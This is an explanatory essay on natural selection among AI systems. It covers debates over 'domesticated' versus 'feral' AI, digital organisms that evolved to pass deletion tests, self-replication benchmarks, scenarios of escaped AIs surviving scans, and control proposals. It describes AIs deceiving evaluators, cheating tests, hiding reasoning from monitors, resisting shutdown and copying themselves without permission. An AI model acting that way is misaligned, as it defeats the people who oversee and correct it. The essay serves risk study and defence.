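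In one market, agents paid 500 units for each wrong answer. In the other, they paid one unit for each fragment of text they wrote, and mistakes cost nothing. The agents never learned these rules or how well they were doing, so they couldn't plan around the rules. An agent that wrote 310 fragments per answer, about the average at the start, lost 210 units a round in the second market and went bankrupt in the fifth round.

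Over ten runs of each market, average accuracy rose from 37% to 94% where mistakes cost money. It fell from 37% to 10% where only answer length cost money, although nothing in that market rewarded wrong answers. Agents with shorter answers survived longer, and short answers left out the working that the model needed to get the sums right.

Pilgrim and colleagues included a control that El and Zou's experiment lacked, a third set of runs in which they removed agents at random. Accuracy rose from 38% to 67% in these runs. The change wasn't statistically significant, but it suggests that rewriting prompts may improve accuracy by itself, so part of the rise in the first market may not be due to selection. The fall in the second market is stronger evidence of selection's effect, because it went against this tendency. In eight of those ten runs, every agent left at the end descended from a single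 founder.

Selection here produced a harmful trait that nobody rewarded, although Pilgrim and colleagues chose two traits that they already knew were linked. Accuracy also had no effect on success in the market, whereas most customers would stop paying for answers that are wrong nine times out of ten. The result applies best to qualities that customers can't easily check.

No experiment described here has let the most capable models train their own successors over many generations, with competition determining which lineages continue. Pilgrim's agents inherited a set of instructions, but the underlying model never changed. Vo's models did pass a trait from one set of weights to another, but each had only one successor, so there was no selection among successors. Competition might preserve traits that would otherwise fade, such as the owl preference, but nobody has yet measured whether it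 would.

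## Selection when people decide which AIs are copied

In Pilgrim's simulated markets, a program replaced bankrupt agents without anyone examining the survivors. At AI companies, people usually decide which models to develop, approve, release and withdraw, and the philosophers Boudry and Friederich base their reply to Hendrycks on this. They accept that AI development meets Lewontin's conditions. But dog breeding also meets those conditions, and it has produced many docile dogs.

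### How Darwinian is AI development?

Very different processes can meet Lewontin's conditions. To compare them, Godfrey-Smith introduced a Darwinian space in his 2009 book *Darwinian Populations and Natural Selection*. It places each population on several scales instead of just classifying it as undergoing natural selection or not. The scales include how accurate copying is, how smooth the fitness landscape is (whether a small change in design usually makes only a small change in fitness), and how far success depends on an individual's own features rather than on luck.

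Most wild animals and plants are typical cases, because their copying is accurate but imperfect, and small improvements add up. Empires are marginal cases, because they grow at one another's expense but have no clear offspring. Most computer viruses are also marginal. Some spread faster than others, but they make exact copies, so there are no new variants to select among.

Boudry and Friederich argue that AI development differs from the typical case in several ways.

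| | Typical natural selection | AI development |
|---|---|---|
| Source of new variants | Random mutation and recombination | Mostly deliberate changes |
| Size of the changes | Mostly small | Sometimes a complete redesign |
| Where traits come from | One or two parents | Earlier models, competitors and published research |
| What decides success | Survival and reproduction | Choices by developers, customers and regulators |

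It is doubtful that borrowing between lineages weakens natural selection, though they think it does because it tangles the lines of descent. Bacteria often acquire genes for antibiotic resistance from quite different lineages, as Open Forum's *The evolution of AI* points out, and resistance spreads faster as a result. Borrowing makes it harder to predict which lineage will win, but it can help a useful or harmful trait reach all of them.

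Foresight is a more important difference. Aircraft engineers understand enough physics to predict what many design changes will do, so they don't have to build and test every possible plane. Foresight can guide both the creation of variants and the choice among them, and Boudry and Friederich think the choice matters more. Even if variants arise at random, a person who breeds the gentlest puppy from each litter will end up with gentle dogs.

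The foresight that guides selection could also come from an AI. *Adapting the Process of Adaptation* (2026) distinguishes three ways in which AI can evolve. In Darwinian evolution, selection acts on variants that already exist. In Lamarckian evolution, later models inherit what earlier ones learned. In agent-directed evolution, the AI itself decides where to focus its search for improvements. Boudry and Friederich expect that an AI steering its own development would use explicit criteria, so selection still wouldn't be blind. But the criteria would then be the AI's own, and selection would make AIs docile only if those criteria favoured docility.

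### Breeding under competition

The philosophers Boudry and Friederich call a population domesticated if people control its reproduction. House cats are only partly domesticated, because most choose their own mates. Current AI models meet the definition, since GPT-4 didn't produce GPT-5 by making altered copies of itself and competing with other models in the wild. If AIs began to copy themselves without supervision, they would "go feral", which Boudry and Friederich agree with Hendrycks could be very dangerous.

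This is a narrow meaning of "domestication", a disputed word. Lord, Larson and colleagues (2025), in *A universally applicable definition for domestication*, object to the common assumption that domestic species are those under human control, because these species have arisen from a wider range of interactions with people. Control over breeding also doesn't guarantee a safe animal, because the outcome depends on what the breeders want. People have bred some dogs for meekness and others for fighting, and an army could choose whichever AI is best at killing.

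Competition between companies can make selection stronger, but which traits it favours depends on what buyers and regulators reward. If customers abandon assistants that ignore instructions, stronger competition will eliminate those assistants sooner.

Aviation is Boudry and Friederich's main example. Airlines compete for passengers, and flying has become much safer, partly because of better engineering and regulation and partly because passengers avoid airlines they think are dangerous. The Lockerbie bombing of 1988 revealed serious security failures at Pan Am, and the legal settlements contributed to the airline's bankruptcy. Their other example is nuclear power, which became one of the safest energy sources per unit of energy produced, even counting its accidents and waste. Critics had predicted that competition to build cheap reactors would erode safety standards.

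Boudry and Friederich acknowledge that AI may be harder to regulate than nuclear reactors. Engineers can identify the main ways a reactor might fail, such as losing its coolant, and write rules for each. A general-purpose AI could do harm in far more ways, from helping someone make a biological weapon to seizing computing power. Engineers also understand reactors much better than they understand the inside of a neural network. The two philosophers argue that neither difference gives selfish AIs an advantage. A system with many uses has to pass many kinds of tests, and farmers bred crops and animals successfully for thousands of years without knowing about genes.

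The examples are most persuasive for failures that customers notice and dislike. A plane crash makes the news, and investigators trace its cause. By contrast, many users liked the sycophantic update to GPT-4o. For harms that are hidden or pleasant, Boudry's own comparison with tobacco companies that designed cigarettes to be as appealing and addictive as possible may fit better. Those companies controlled their product completely and competed hard for customers, and the product became more harmful.

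### The dispute over "Evolvable AI"

The biologists Viktor Müller and Eörs Szathmáry and the AI researcher Luc Steels are more pessimistic in *Evolvable AI*, published in *PNAS* in April 2026. The abstract distinguishes breeder scenarios, in which people set the criteria for fitness and control reproduction, from ecosystem scenarios, in which selection arises in an open environment and human control erodes.

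Boudry considers this the same as his own distinction between domesticated and feral AI. He replied in May with a Quillette essay, *Why AI Is Not About to Go Feral*, and then with a shorter commentary in *PNAS*. The three authors responded to the commentary in July. Both sides accept that uncontrolled evolution would be dangerous and that breeding is safer, but they disagree about how long people can remain effective breeders.

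Müller, Steels and Szathmáry argue that animal breeders kept control because they selected for traits such as fur colour or the taste of milk, which don't help an animal escape. By contrast, selecting AIs for cognitive ability may erode control, according to a figure caption from their paper reproduced in HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research's *AI species evolving like organisms may soon emerge*. People can manage a bull because they are cleverer than it is, but AI developers are trying to make AIs at least as clever as people.

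Boudry responds with the example of chess programs. Programmers have selected them for playing strength for decades, and they now play far better than any person but are no harder to control than before. In his view, a desire for dominance has to come from deliberate programming or from thousands of generations of blind selection.

Chess programs are good evidence that a system can become more capable without acquiring a desire to escape, but much weaker evidence about the ability to escape, because they can only choose moves. Developers select AI agents for writing code, operating computers and understanding people, all of which would help an agent evade control if something led it to try. The biologists' account of animal breeding is also too simple, because dog breeders did select for obedience, a trait that affects control, while improving other traits.

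So a breeder can select for ability and obedience together, and how hard this is depends on how closely the two are linked. Pilgrim and colleagues measured the link between two other traits, accuracy and answer length, and found a correlation of 0.82 across 1,751 agents. If the relationship is roughly linear, agents chosen for answers one standard deviation shorter than average will also be about 0.82 standard deviations less accurate, on average. With no correlation, choosing shorter answers wouldn't change accuracy. Neither Boudry nor his critics offer a comparable figure for intelligence and controllability, and without one, the examples of chess programs and bulls can't settle how hard it is to select for both.

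Müller, Steels and Szathmáry also object that Boudry and Friederich assume centralised control over which AIs are selected. Anyone can copy and modify a model whose weights are public, and its users' aims may be very different from its developer's. A company may train a model to be docile, but a social media platform may then select versions that hold people's attention, and criminals may select versions that evade filters.

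Boudry replies that breeding was always decentralised. Thousands of farmers and dog owners made their own choices, often without much thought, and produced many different breeds. Having many selectors should therefore make it less likely that all AIs develop the same bad trait. If some people choose AIs for harmful purposes, he blames those people rather than blind evolution.

Diversity helps only where the selectors' preferences differ. A school, a law firm and a fraudster want different work from an AI, but all three would like it to be cheap. Pilgrim and colleagues point out that most real AI systems limit or charge for the text that models produce, so pressure towards short answers could be widespread. In their experiment, that pressure alone produced agents with instructions such as "Silence is mandatory", and most of those agents' answers were wrong. Boudry may be right about blame,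 but that doesn't affect whether a harmful trait will spread.

*Reply to Boudry* (Müller, Steels and Szathmáry, July 2026) concentrates on the limits of testing. Evaluators of complex AIs will have to judge them by their "phenotype", or observable behaviour, and may miss rare but catastrophic failures. Suppose a model does something disastrous once in 100,000 tasks. A developer who tests it on 10,000 tasks has about a 90% chance of seeing nothing wrong. If customers then give it a million tasks a day, it will fail about ten times a day.

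Boudry accepts this but says that breeders have always been in the same position, choosing dogs by behaviour and appearance without knowing what was happening in the genes. This is true, but breeders' mistakes usually spread slowly. Boudry and Friederich mention that breeding sometimes made potatoes poisonous by reactivating a dormant gene. A farmer who grew such a potato would probably discover the problem before the variety was grown around the world, whereas a company can put a new model on thousands of machines in a day.

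The two sides also interpret the Darwin Gödel Machine differently. Müller, Steels and Szathmáry see it as a step towards an ecosystem, because its agents improve their own code in an open-ended search. Boudry contrasts it with Tierra, a simulation in which small programs copied themselves and competed for memory and processor time. Parasites evolved in Tierra without anyone choosing them, whereas people set the coding tests that largely determined which agents in the Darwin Gödel Machine left descendants.

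Boudry is right that people were in charge, but the machine's cheating agent got a perfect score on a test they had set. A breeder can therefore fully control the criterion and still get something other than the trait that criterion was meant to measure.

The dispute over deception is less settled. Müller, Steels and Szathmáry say that models already behave deceptively, which makes it harder for people to tell which systems are safe. Boudry responds that AI companies retrain models when they see such behaviour, so deception reduces a model's fitness. He cites evidence that newer models score better on tests of alignment, which measure how well models do what people intend. But retraining penalises only the deception that developers detect, and in the extension of Harris's model, deceivers kept their advantage unless developers caught enough of them. The scores could also have risen because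 models got better at recognising the tests.

Boudry and Friederich's more theoretical reply is that an AI would hide selfish aims from its breeders only if it already had them, so hiding can't explain where the selfishness came from. For natural selection to be responsible, AIs would have to become slightly more selfish over many generations without the developers noticing and selecting against it. In July, Müller and colleagues answered that it makes little difference to the danger whether deception comes from evolution or from training, because both kinds give AIs leverage over people, which could help them begin to copy themselves without permission.

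Finally, Müller and colleagues appeal to the precautionary principle. Since some experts think that AI could cause society to collapse, they argue that people should act on the worst outcome within the range of expert opinion. Boudry objects that caution can do harm too. He cites opposition to nuclear power, which led to more deaths from fossil fuel air pollution. But he would make an exception for irreversible catastrophes, and he supports a ban on releasing self-replicating AI agents, so the two sides disagree less in practice than their arguments suggest. Neither the appeal to precaution nor Boudry's reply helps to establish how likely the catastrophe is.

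### Digital organisms that passed the test

*The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018) describes an experiment directly relevant to the argument that hiding presupposes selfishness. The computer scientist Charles Ofria was using Avida, a program in which small pieces of code copy themselves, mutate and compete, and he wanted to stop these digital organisms from evolving faster replication. Whenever a mutation occurred, the system measured how fast the mutant replicated in a separate test environment and deleted it if it was faster than its parent.

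Replication rates stayed level for a while and then rose anyway. The organisms had evolved to respond to differences between the inputs in the test and main environments. They stopped replicating during the test, so the system didn't delete them, but they replicated quickly in the main environment.

Ofria then made the test inputs resemble the normal ones, so the organisms could no longer tell the two environments apart. They evolved to use random numbers instead. An organism that performed a speed-boosting task half the time had a 50% chance of not performing it during the test and so passing. It could then benefit from the task in the main environment. Its exact copies had no new mutations, so they didn't face the test. AI development may be similar, since a model has to pass its pre-release tests only once before the company makes thousands of copies.

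These organisms had no aims to conceal and did not know they were being tested. The experiment therefore shows that behaviour which defeats a test can evolve without prior selfishness, contrary to what Boudry and Friederich's reply suggests. It also illustrates a warning in the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research's account of *Evolvable AI* that imperfect control over reproduction selects most strongly for traits that help organisms escape that control.

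Boudry could reasonably answer that Avida isn't a breeder scenario. Ofria decided which mutants to remove, but the survivors copied themselves and competed for space, so being faster was always an advantage. A company's models don't copy themselves, and a model that behaves differently after testing gains nothing unless customers or managers reward the difference. The experiment applies to AI companies to the extent that customers or managers do reward it. For example, an agent that cuts corners only when it isn't being evaluated might finish more work and so win more customers.

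Avida shows that the line between breeder and ecosystem can be hard to draw. Rana and Singh (2026), in *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, find the distinction useful but think regulators can't apply it without measurable thresholds. They propose assessing the whole system around a model, not just the model, for its capacity to evolve.

Ofria had relied on a single test in a separate environment. He eventually succeeded by tracking replication rates along each lineage and removing any organism that replicated faster than its ancestors. *Evolutionary Safety of Recursive Self-Improving AI* (2026) recommends something similar for AI, with evaluators tracking how safety changes from each system to its successors as well as testing each version separately.

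### Choosing hens and choosing cages

In work published in 1996, William Muir found that breeding from the most productive laying hens also favoured aggression, even though people fully controlled the breeding. When hens share a cage, one hen can lay more eggs by bullying the others away from the food. The aggression reduced the cage's total egg production.

Muir instead caged hens in family groups and kept or rejected each group according to its combined performance. A bully no longer gained from harming its cagemates, because their lost eggs counted against it. Between the second and third generations, annual mortality in the selected line fell from 68% to about 9%, and the number of eggs per hen housed more than doubled.

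This case supports Müller and colleagues, because breeders who wanted eggs also got violent hens, even though no animal escaped their control or hid anything. It also supports Boudry, because Muir solved the problem by changing what he selected for, without needing to understand the hens' genes.

An AI company could repeat the farmers' original mistake by having many agents share computing power and copying whichever one completes the most tasks. An agent could then appear to be the best by taking more than its share of the computing power or claiming credit for others' work. Copying the most productive team instead would remove that advantage, but it would also favour teams that cooperate to fool the evaluator. Muir didn't face this risk when selecting hens, because hens can't misreport how many eggs they lay.

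### What AI companies did in 2026

In September 2026, the *Wall Street Journal* reported that OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, a model it had planned to release in October. In internal alignment tests, the model hadn't reliably kept to what it was authorised to do. OpenAI reportedly kept the base model for further training.

The shelving is some of the best evidence for Boudry's view. A company under intense competitive pressure found an undesirable trait and refused to release the model that had it, much as a breeder refuses to breed from a dog that bites. Hendrycks's argument suggests that such a company would release the model anyway. But one decision can't show that companies will usually act this way, and nobody outside a company would learn of a faulty model that passed its checks.

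Müller and colleagues can point to the base model, which is normally the version that exists before the later training that shapes a model's behaviour. If the fault arose in that later training, OpenAI could discard it and keep the base. But if the fault began in the base, OpenAI withdrew one model but kept building others from the same base. Experiments on inheritance give some reason for concern, because traits persist more easily when a developer keeps training the same weights than when it starts afresh.

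Repeated testing doesn't remove this uncertainty. Suppose retraining corrects the fault half the time, and the tests pass every sound version but catch only 90% of the faulty ones. About 9% of the versions that pass will still have the fault. If retraining works only one time in ten, about 47% of the versions that pass will be faulty, even though the tests are the same. A passing score is therefore much more reassuring if the developer knows what caused the fault and has reason to think retraining removed it.

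Anthropic's system cards show a small change in the other direction, from a stated risk of "very low" for Claude Opus 5 to "low" for Claude Opus 5.5. Müller and colleagues could see this as the trade-off they describe between usefulness and controllability, in which a more capable model is also somewhat riskier. Boudry could reply that the risk is still low, and that a breeder who notices and reports a change is well placed to correct it.

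A change in rating from "very low" to "low" doesn't support much of a conclusion either way. The model's behaviour may have become worse, or the evaluation or the amount of use may have changed. *Evolutionary Safety of Recursive Self-Improving AI* explains that a comparison between versions needs the same evaluator and the same environment. Otherwise the rating might rise because the evaluators became stricter or learned about a new kind of failure. The paper also separates the rate of failure from total exposure. If a new model fails as often per task as the old one but does ten times as many tasks, it will cause ten times as many incidents.

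OpenAI also reported that GPT-6 Astra's reasoning had become harder to monitor. Developers search the steps that a reasoning model writes out for signs of cheating or other misbehaviour. These steps are an imperfect record of how the model reached its answer, but they give developers evidence beyond its final behaviour. As the steps become less informative, developers come closer to the situation that Müller and colleagues describe, in which they can judge a model only by what it does.

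Boudry could again reply that breeders managed without such a record, but dogs couldn't recognise an official evaluation and behave differently during it, so their breeders had less need for one. OpenAI could also select for readable reasoning. This would need some care, because developers who reject every model whose written reasoning looks suspicious will favour both models that don't misbehave and models that misbehave without writing it down.

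## Selection when AIs copy themselves

A company can shelve a model only while it controls the copies. If an AI could copy itself onto unsupervised machines, no manager or customer would have to approve the next generation, and whichever versions spread best would become common. Boudry and Friederich agree with Müller, Steels and Szathmáry that this scenario would be dangerous, but the two groups disagree about how close it is and how bad the outcome would be.

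Uncontrolled evolution of this kind has four requirements:

1. A working copy. An AI has to get its weights and scaffold onto another machine and start them running.
2. Resources. The copy needs chips and electricity, and has to keep them long enough to make copies of its own.
3. Inherited changes. Some copies have to differ from their parents in ways that affect how well they spread, and pass those differences on.
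4. Enough generations for the better spreaders to become common.

Researchers have seen AIs make working copies of themselves in experiments, and have tested some of the skills needed to obtain resources. AI systems in research routinely inherit changes from earlier ones, but people or their programs decide what to copy. Only simulations show what happens when all four requirements are met together.

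### Making a copy and keeping it running

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, has tests for the skills an AI would need to replicate itself. *RepliBench*, the paper that introduced them, groups the skills into obtaining resources, obtaining the model's weights, starting a copy on new computers and keeping it running. In early 2023, the best model succeeded less than 5% of the time on 11 of these tests. By summer 2025, two models succeeded more than 60% of the time, according to AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published that December.

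AISI still thought that models were unlikely to succeed in copying themselves under real-world conditions. According to Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK’s AISI finds*, this was partly because models struggled to gain and keep access to new computers. AISI also had no evidence at that point of models spontaneously trying to replicate.

The 60% figure comes from tests of separate steps, not of the whole process, and the tests often use simulated versions of services such as payment processors. AISI's *RepliBench* explains that a model that fails the steps probably can't replicate, but one that passes them all might still fail to put them together. If replication took four steps in a row and each worked 60% of the time, a single attempt would succeed about 13% of the time. Repeated attempts would improve those odds, but none would succeed if one step,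 such as an identity check, always failed.

Later statements suggest further progress. *Evolvable AI*, published in April 2026, said that known agents were not capable of full self-replication, according to The Brighter Side of News' *Evolvable AI could push technology into a new phase of evolution*. In July, Müller and colleagues cited one study in which AI systems replicated without explicit prompting and another in which they made unauthorised copies of themselves. The two statements are compatible if "full" self-replication includes surviving without human help. Müller and colleagues say this copying is "not yet a consequence of evolution", but they think it could lead to evolution.

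Whether copies spread also depends on how many lasting copies each one makes before somebody shuts it down. If the average is 0.8, a thousand copies shrink to about 107 after ten generations. If it is 1.2, they grow to about 6,200. A modest improvement in avoiding shutdown could therefore turn a shrinking population into a growing one. AISI's success rates don't measure how close any model is to an average of one, above which the population grows.

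### Copying without evolving

Copying a model without changing its weights adds no new variation. A million identical copies could do a great deal of damage, but selection could not favour any of them over the others. If several different models escaped, the one that spread fastest would become the most common, and selection would then have no differences left to act on.

However, variation could come from other parts of the system. The agents in Pilgrim's simulated markets all used the same model and inherited only rewritten instructions, yet selection made one population much less accurate. An escaped agent might pass on an edited scaffold or notes about what had worked. It might also train its copies further or merge its weights with another model's.

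Such changes needn't be random. The HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research points out that AIs could inherit acquired traits and improve themselves by design. They could also adapt public code instead of inventing every tool that would help them spread. *Evolvable AI* compares this to the way a cancer uses developmental programs already in its host's genome instead of evolving the ability to grow from scratch.

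### How many generations it would take

Boudry thinks evolution in the wild could give AIs an instinct for self-preservation, but only after millions of rounds of selection and reproduction. Whether that number is reasonable depends on where the changes between generations come from.

*Adapting the Process of Adaptation* models individuals that choose between two actions, only one of which succeeds in any generation. Everyone faces the same conditions, so a lineage that always chooses one action dies out when the other succeeds. A lineage grows fastest if the share of its members choosing each action matches how often that action succeeds.

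Suppose conditions change so that one of two actions succeeds 90% of the time, while most of the population still splits evenly between them. A lineage with a 90:10 split will on average grow about 1.44 times as fast per generation as the rest. It needs about 38 generations to reach half the population if it starts at one in a million, and about 75 if it starts at one in a trillion. Selection alone can't create such a lineage if none exists.

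When individuals learn and pass on what they learn, adaptation no longer depends on a rare type that already happens to be right. In the model, adaptation is faster still when individuals generate several variants of themselves and keep the best, as long as learning works well enough. AIs that can do this may therefore need far fewer rounds than the millions Boudry describes.

But agents that improve faster don't necessarily get better at spreading. If individuals in the model judge their variants by a standard that doesn't reflect how well those variants spread, searching harder leads them to the wrong behaviour sooner. For example, an escaped coding agent that kept improving its test scores might become a better programmer without leaving more copies. Selection would favour agents whose own standards happened to help them spread, but this could take much longer.

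Past selection by humans might also slow the change. A commenter on Boudry's essay observes that feral dogs still wag their tails and are more likely to lick people than bite them, because their ancestors were pets. An escaped AI would similarly start with whatever docility its developers had trained into it. Unlike a dog, however, an AI might be able to rewrite that docility, in which case it would offer less protection.

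### Tierra

Boudry contrasts the Darwin Gödel Machine with Tierra, a simulation by Tom Ray that met all four requirements on a very small scale more than 30 years ago. Tierra's short programs copied themselves while competing for memory and processor time. Copying was imperfect, so some descendants differed from their parents. Ray gave the programs no task or score, so a program's fitness depended only on how many copies it left.

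Some of the programs that evolved were parasites, which lacked copying instructions and used a neighbour's instead. If a complete program has 80 instructions, a parasite has 45, and copying takes one step per instruction, the parasite can make 16 copies in the time the complete program makes 9. Parasites could evolve without anyone designing them, because a program that lost its copying instructions could reproduce faster whenever a complete program was within reach.

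The parasites' advantage depended on having hosts to exploit. As parasites multiplied, any host whose copying instructions they couldn't use left more descendants than its neighbours, so resistance spread. Then hyperparasites evolved, which exploited the parasites. Cooperative programs also appeared, and cheats invaded them. At each stage, the programs that were already common determined which new variants would do well.

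In Avida, the later system that Ofria used, competition between host and parasite programs repeatedly led to more complex functions. Neither system needed intelligent programs to produce this behaviour. But both were much simpler than a language model on the internet, and their designers built them so that programs could copy themselves in them. An escaped AI would have to find room on computers that other people own and protect.

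### Selfish behaviour as the default

*Evolvable AI* concludes that selfish behaviour is the default when multiplication, heredity, variation and selection combine in an ecosystem. Its abstract, as reproduced by the Living Library, says that selfish replication reliably leads to cheating, parasitism, deception and manipulation, even in very simple systems.

When AIs copy themselves, the number of copies an AI gets no longer depends on how useful it is to people. Suppose half of a population of escaped AIs use 5% of their resources to check that their actions are safe, and so make 5% fewer copies than the rest in each generation. After 100 generations, the careful AIs make up only about 0.6% of the population. They decline because the checks use resources that could go to copying and nobody rewards the AIs that run them, even though nothing selects for harm directly.

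AIs that copy themselves could harm people without being more intelligent than them or intending harm. The rabies virus is far simpler than the mammals it infects, yet it changes their behaviour in ways that help it spread. Cyanobacteria made much of the planet hostile to earlier forms of life by filling the atmosphere with oxygen from photosynthesis. Müller, Steels and Szathmáry expect a similar conflict over resources, because an AI that replicates efficiently would eventually divert some that people need to survive.

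Selfishness is the default outcome, but not the only possible one. Tierra also produced cooperation, and escaped AIs would at first depend on people to supply electricity and maintain computers. An AI that earned its server fees by doing honest work might last longer than one that stole computing power and attracted attention. It could still do a lot of harm, since the person paying for the work might be a fraudster.

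### What eradication leaves behind

Antibiotics kill susceptible bacteria and leave resistant ones to multiply. *Evolvable AI* expects incomplete attempts to remove evolving AIs to have the same effect.

Suppose a million copies of an AI are running, and 100 of them have a change that hides them from a security scan. Each scan removes 99% of the ordinary copies, and no copy reproduces between scans. The first scan leaves about 10,000 ordinary copies, the second leaves 100, and the third leaves one. The hidden copies rise from 0.01% of the population to 1%, then 50%, then 99%. The three scans remove about 99.99% of all copies, but they can't detect most of the 101 or so that remain. If those copies start reproducing again, the new population will be resistant to the scan from the beginning.

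If all million copies had been ordinary, a fourth scan would probably have removed the last one. Incomplete control is therefore much less of a problem when AIs only copy themselves than when the copies also vary and pass on their differences. The HUN-REN Centre says that human control over AI reproduction must be "absolute and complete". Less than complete control might still work against an evolving population if each copy of every variant left, on average, fewer than one lasting copy per generation, but defenders couldn't know whether this was so until they had found the hidden variants.

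### A lasting contest

Boudry accepts the comparison with antibiotics. He thinks it plausible that some self-replicating AIs will eventually escape or be released, and that eliminating them all would be very hard. He notes that smallpox is the only human infectious disease ever eradicated. But he expects a lasting arms race that neither side wins permanently.

Boudry's main evidence is the history of computer viruses. A new virus has an advantage until defenders recognise it, and some viruses change their own code to delay this. But defenders have always caught up long before a virus infected every computer, and decades of this contest haven't produced a true catastrophe. Boudry expects well-behaved AIs to help track down the feral ones. He adds that parasites almost never wipe out their host populations, and that biological viruses often evolve to become less lethal.

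Boudry allows for one exception, in which an AI with a slight advantage improves so quickly that it wins before anyone can respond. He considers this very unlikely because other evolutionary contests don't end that way. Humans did drive several large animals to extinction, but he argues that those animals couldn't compete with human intelligence and technology, whereas feral AIs would face domesticated ones.

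The comparison with computer viruses leaves out several differences that could matter. Most viruses change only when people write new strains, but an AI that could study a defence, change its approach and pass on the change might not have to wait for a programmer. Boudry's defenders would have AI too, so the outcome would depend on which side adapted faster, and we can't tell that from the record of ordinary viruses. The defending AIs might also share weaknesses with the escaped ones if both came from the same base model.

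A parasite that kills all its hosts usually dies with them. Escaped AIs would be in a similar position while they depended on people to maintain their hardware, but this constraint would weaken if they learned to maintain it themselves. *Evolvable AI* lists maintenance among the things people still provide. Even if escaped AIs didn't wipe people out, they could do terrible harm, as smallpox did for centuries. Boudry's argument mainly concerns extinction and permanent defeat, so it does little to rule out severe and continuing damage.

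### People and AI as one unit of selection

AIs that spread might also become partners that people can't do without. In *Major evolutionary transitions in individuality between humans and AI*, the evolutionary biologist Rainey (2023) proposes that selection could come to act on people and AI together. Rainey compares this to the origin of complex cells, in which two kinds of microbe joined and came to reproduce together, and selection then acted on the combination.

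An outside rule can start this process before the partners depend on each other. In an experiment Rainey describes, researchers grew 60 small communities of red and green bacteria that differed only in their fluorescent markers. Every 48 hours, they used half of the communities to start the next 60. The green bacteria grew faster and took over when the researchers picked communities at random, but both colours persisted through 35 rounds when they picked those closest to an even mixture.

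For people and AI, the rule might be that every child receives a device carrying what the parents' devices have learned. Families would then pass on AIs as well as genes, and combinations of the two that left more children would become more common. Rainey expects people to grow more dependent on their devices until the rule is no longer needed. He also worries that governments or religious groups could influence what the devices pass on.

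Parents already hand down phones, applications and accounts, but selection through human births would be very slow. Fifty generations of 25 years would take 1,250 years, and the AI would change many times within each generation. A child's device might also keep very little of what the AI on the parents' devices had learned, and then the combination of human and AI would hardly be inherited.

Businesses could provide a faster route, which Rainey explores in *Autogenic transitions in individuality* (2026). Companies compete, but they don't normally produce offspring that resemble them. If an AI system held a company's routines, knowledge and training methods, its owners could copy the system to a new site and recruit staff to work with it. Competition would then favour combinations of business and AI that reproduced reliably. Rainey thinks such companies would probably select, train and keep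 people according to how well they followed the AI's routines.

He also considers partnerships between people and AIs that replicate independently. Cooperation could spread if it helped both, but their interests might diverge, so each would need some way to punish or leave a bad partner. A person who couldn't work, travel or get medical care without an AI would have little power to leave.

In every known transition of this kind, the parts lost autonomy. The microbe that became the mitochondrion, the part of the cell that supplies energy, lost most of its genome and came under the control of the nucleus. Rainey warns that people could likewise become essential but subordinate, and that having created AI would not protect them. Selection on the combination of people and AI would favour whichever partner coordinated it best.

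Rainey calls his analysis speculative, and the bacterial experiment shows only that selection on pairs can work when someone enforces it. According to a press release about his 2025 paper with Michael Hochberg, published on the German science news service idw, the outcome depends less on the technology than on how societies, governments and institutions shape the relationship. The release also says that past losses of autonomy produced more complex and stable forms of organisation. But a stable combination isn't necessarily good for the people in it.

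## Proposals for keeping selection under control

Selection occurs when AIs leave copies, differ in how many they leave, and pass those differences on. Most proposals for controlling it are meant to weaken one of these conditions. Others are meant to slow the race between companies, so that people have time to check one generation of AI before it helps build the next.

### Controlling who can copy an AI

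Müller, Steels and Szathmáry mainly recommend that AI reproduction stay under complete and centralised human control, according to the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research. In practice, somebody would have to decide who may hold a model's weights and which machines may run them. This would end the public release of weights, which lets outside researchers study models and small companies adapt them. It would also come too late for models whose weights are already public, since nobody can recall every copy. Central control also wouldn't stop a fault from spreading if the authority approved the faulty model.

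Rana and Singh want regulators to have a way of telling when a system warrants such controls. Their "evolvability risk assessment" would look for five properties in the whole system around a model:

1. Copying: it can start new instances of itself without human help.
2. Inheritance: its prompts, memories, tools, code or adapters (small add-ons that change a model's behaviour) persist.
3. Variation: it can rewrite, retrain or merge these parts, or make new tools.
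4. Selection: rewards, test scores, sales or the ability to evade removal affect which versions continue.
5. Access: it can use browsers, command lines, cloud computing, robots or an organisation's procedures.

The Darwin Gödel Machine has at least the last four. So do many commercial agents that save notes and compete for customers, which means the assessment would flag many systems. Rana and Singh propose fixed limits rather than a score at which a system becomes too evolvable. An agent would not be allowed to acquire cloud computing by itself or deploy itself without supervision, and it would have to pass shutdown tests specified in advance. Each variant would also carry a digital signature so that its developer could revoke it. But revocation works only on machines that check the signature, and a criminal running stolen weights could turn the check off.

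Developers of high-impact agents would also have to keep lineage records of prompts, memories, tools, merged models and the reward models used in training. Ofria's experience with Avida supports this, because he stopped the fast replicators only when he began tracking lineages. But the records could be expensive, and storing every memory of a popular assistant would include a great deal of information about its users.

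### Changing what earns resources

Harris would allocate computing power by objective tests instead of human opinion. His theorem also requires an upper limit on fitness, which a developer could impose by capping the resources that any design's descendants receive. In the earlier example with four types of AI, deceivers made up 98% of the population after ten generations. If fitness were capped at 2 instead of reaching 3, their share would level off at about 67%, because the capable deceiver would lose its advantage over the capable honest type.

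The cap would also limit gains in capability. The less capable deceiver, with a fitness of 2, would now spread as fast as the capable types, so the share of capable AIs would also stop at 67% instead of reaching 98%. A company that capped its best designs would improve more slowly and might lose to a competitor that didn't.

Hendrycks proposes that developers give AIs objectives that include people's interests as well as the task, and look inside models for signs of harmful aims. He also proposes institutions that encourage cooperation, so that companies and AIs gain less from selfish behaviour. Nobody yet knows how to write down people's interests precisely enough to include them in an AI's objectives, and institutions help only if they bind the companies with the most to gain from ignoring them.

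OpenAI already uses a form of internal inspection. Its monitoring system runs classifiers on a model's activations, the numbers the model computes as it produces each fragment of text. The classifiers refer anything worrying to automated investigators, which examine the model's actions and any available reasoning. If staff can't establish within 30 minutes that an alert about a critical security boundary is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) reports that the monitoring adds about 20% to the computing power needed to run the monitored models. Tighter security around training has also delayed OpenAI's research.

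### Why punishing visible faults can backfire

If an automated grader reads a model's written reasoning and deducts marks when the model admits to cheating, training will favour versions that cheat without saying so. Developers then lose the evidence that would have revealed the cheating.

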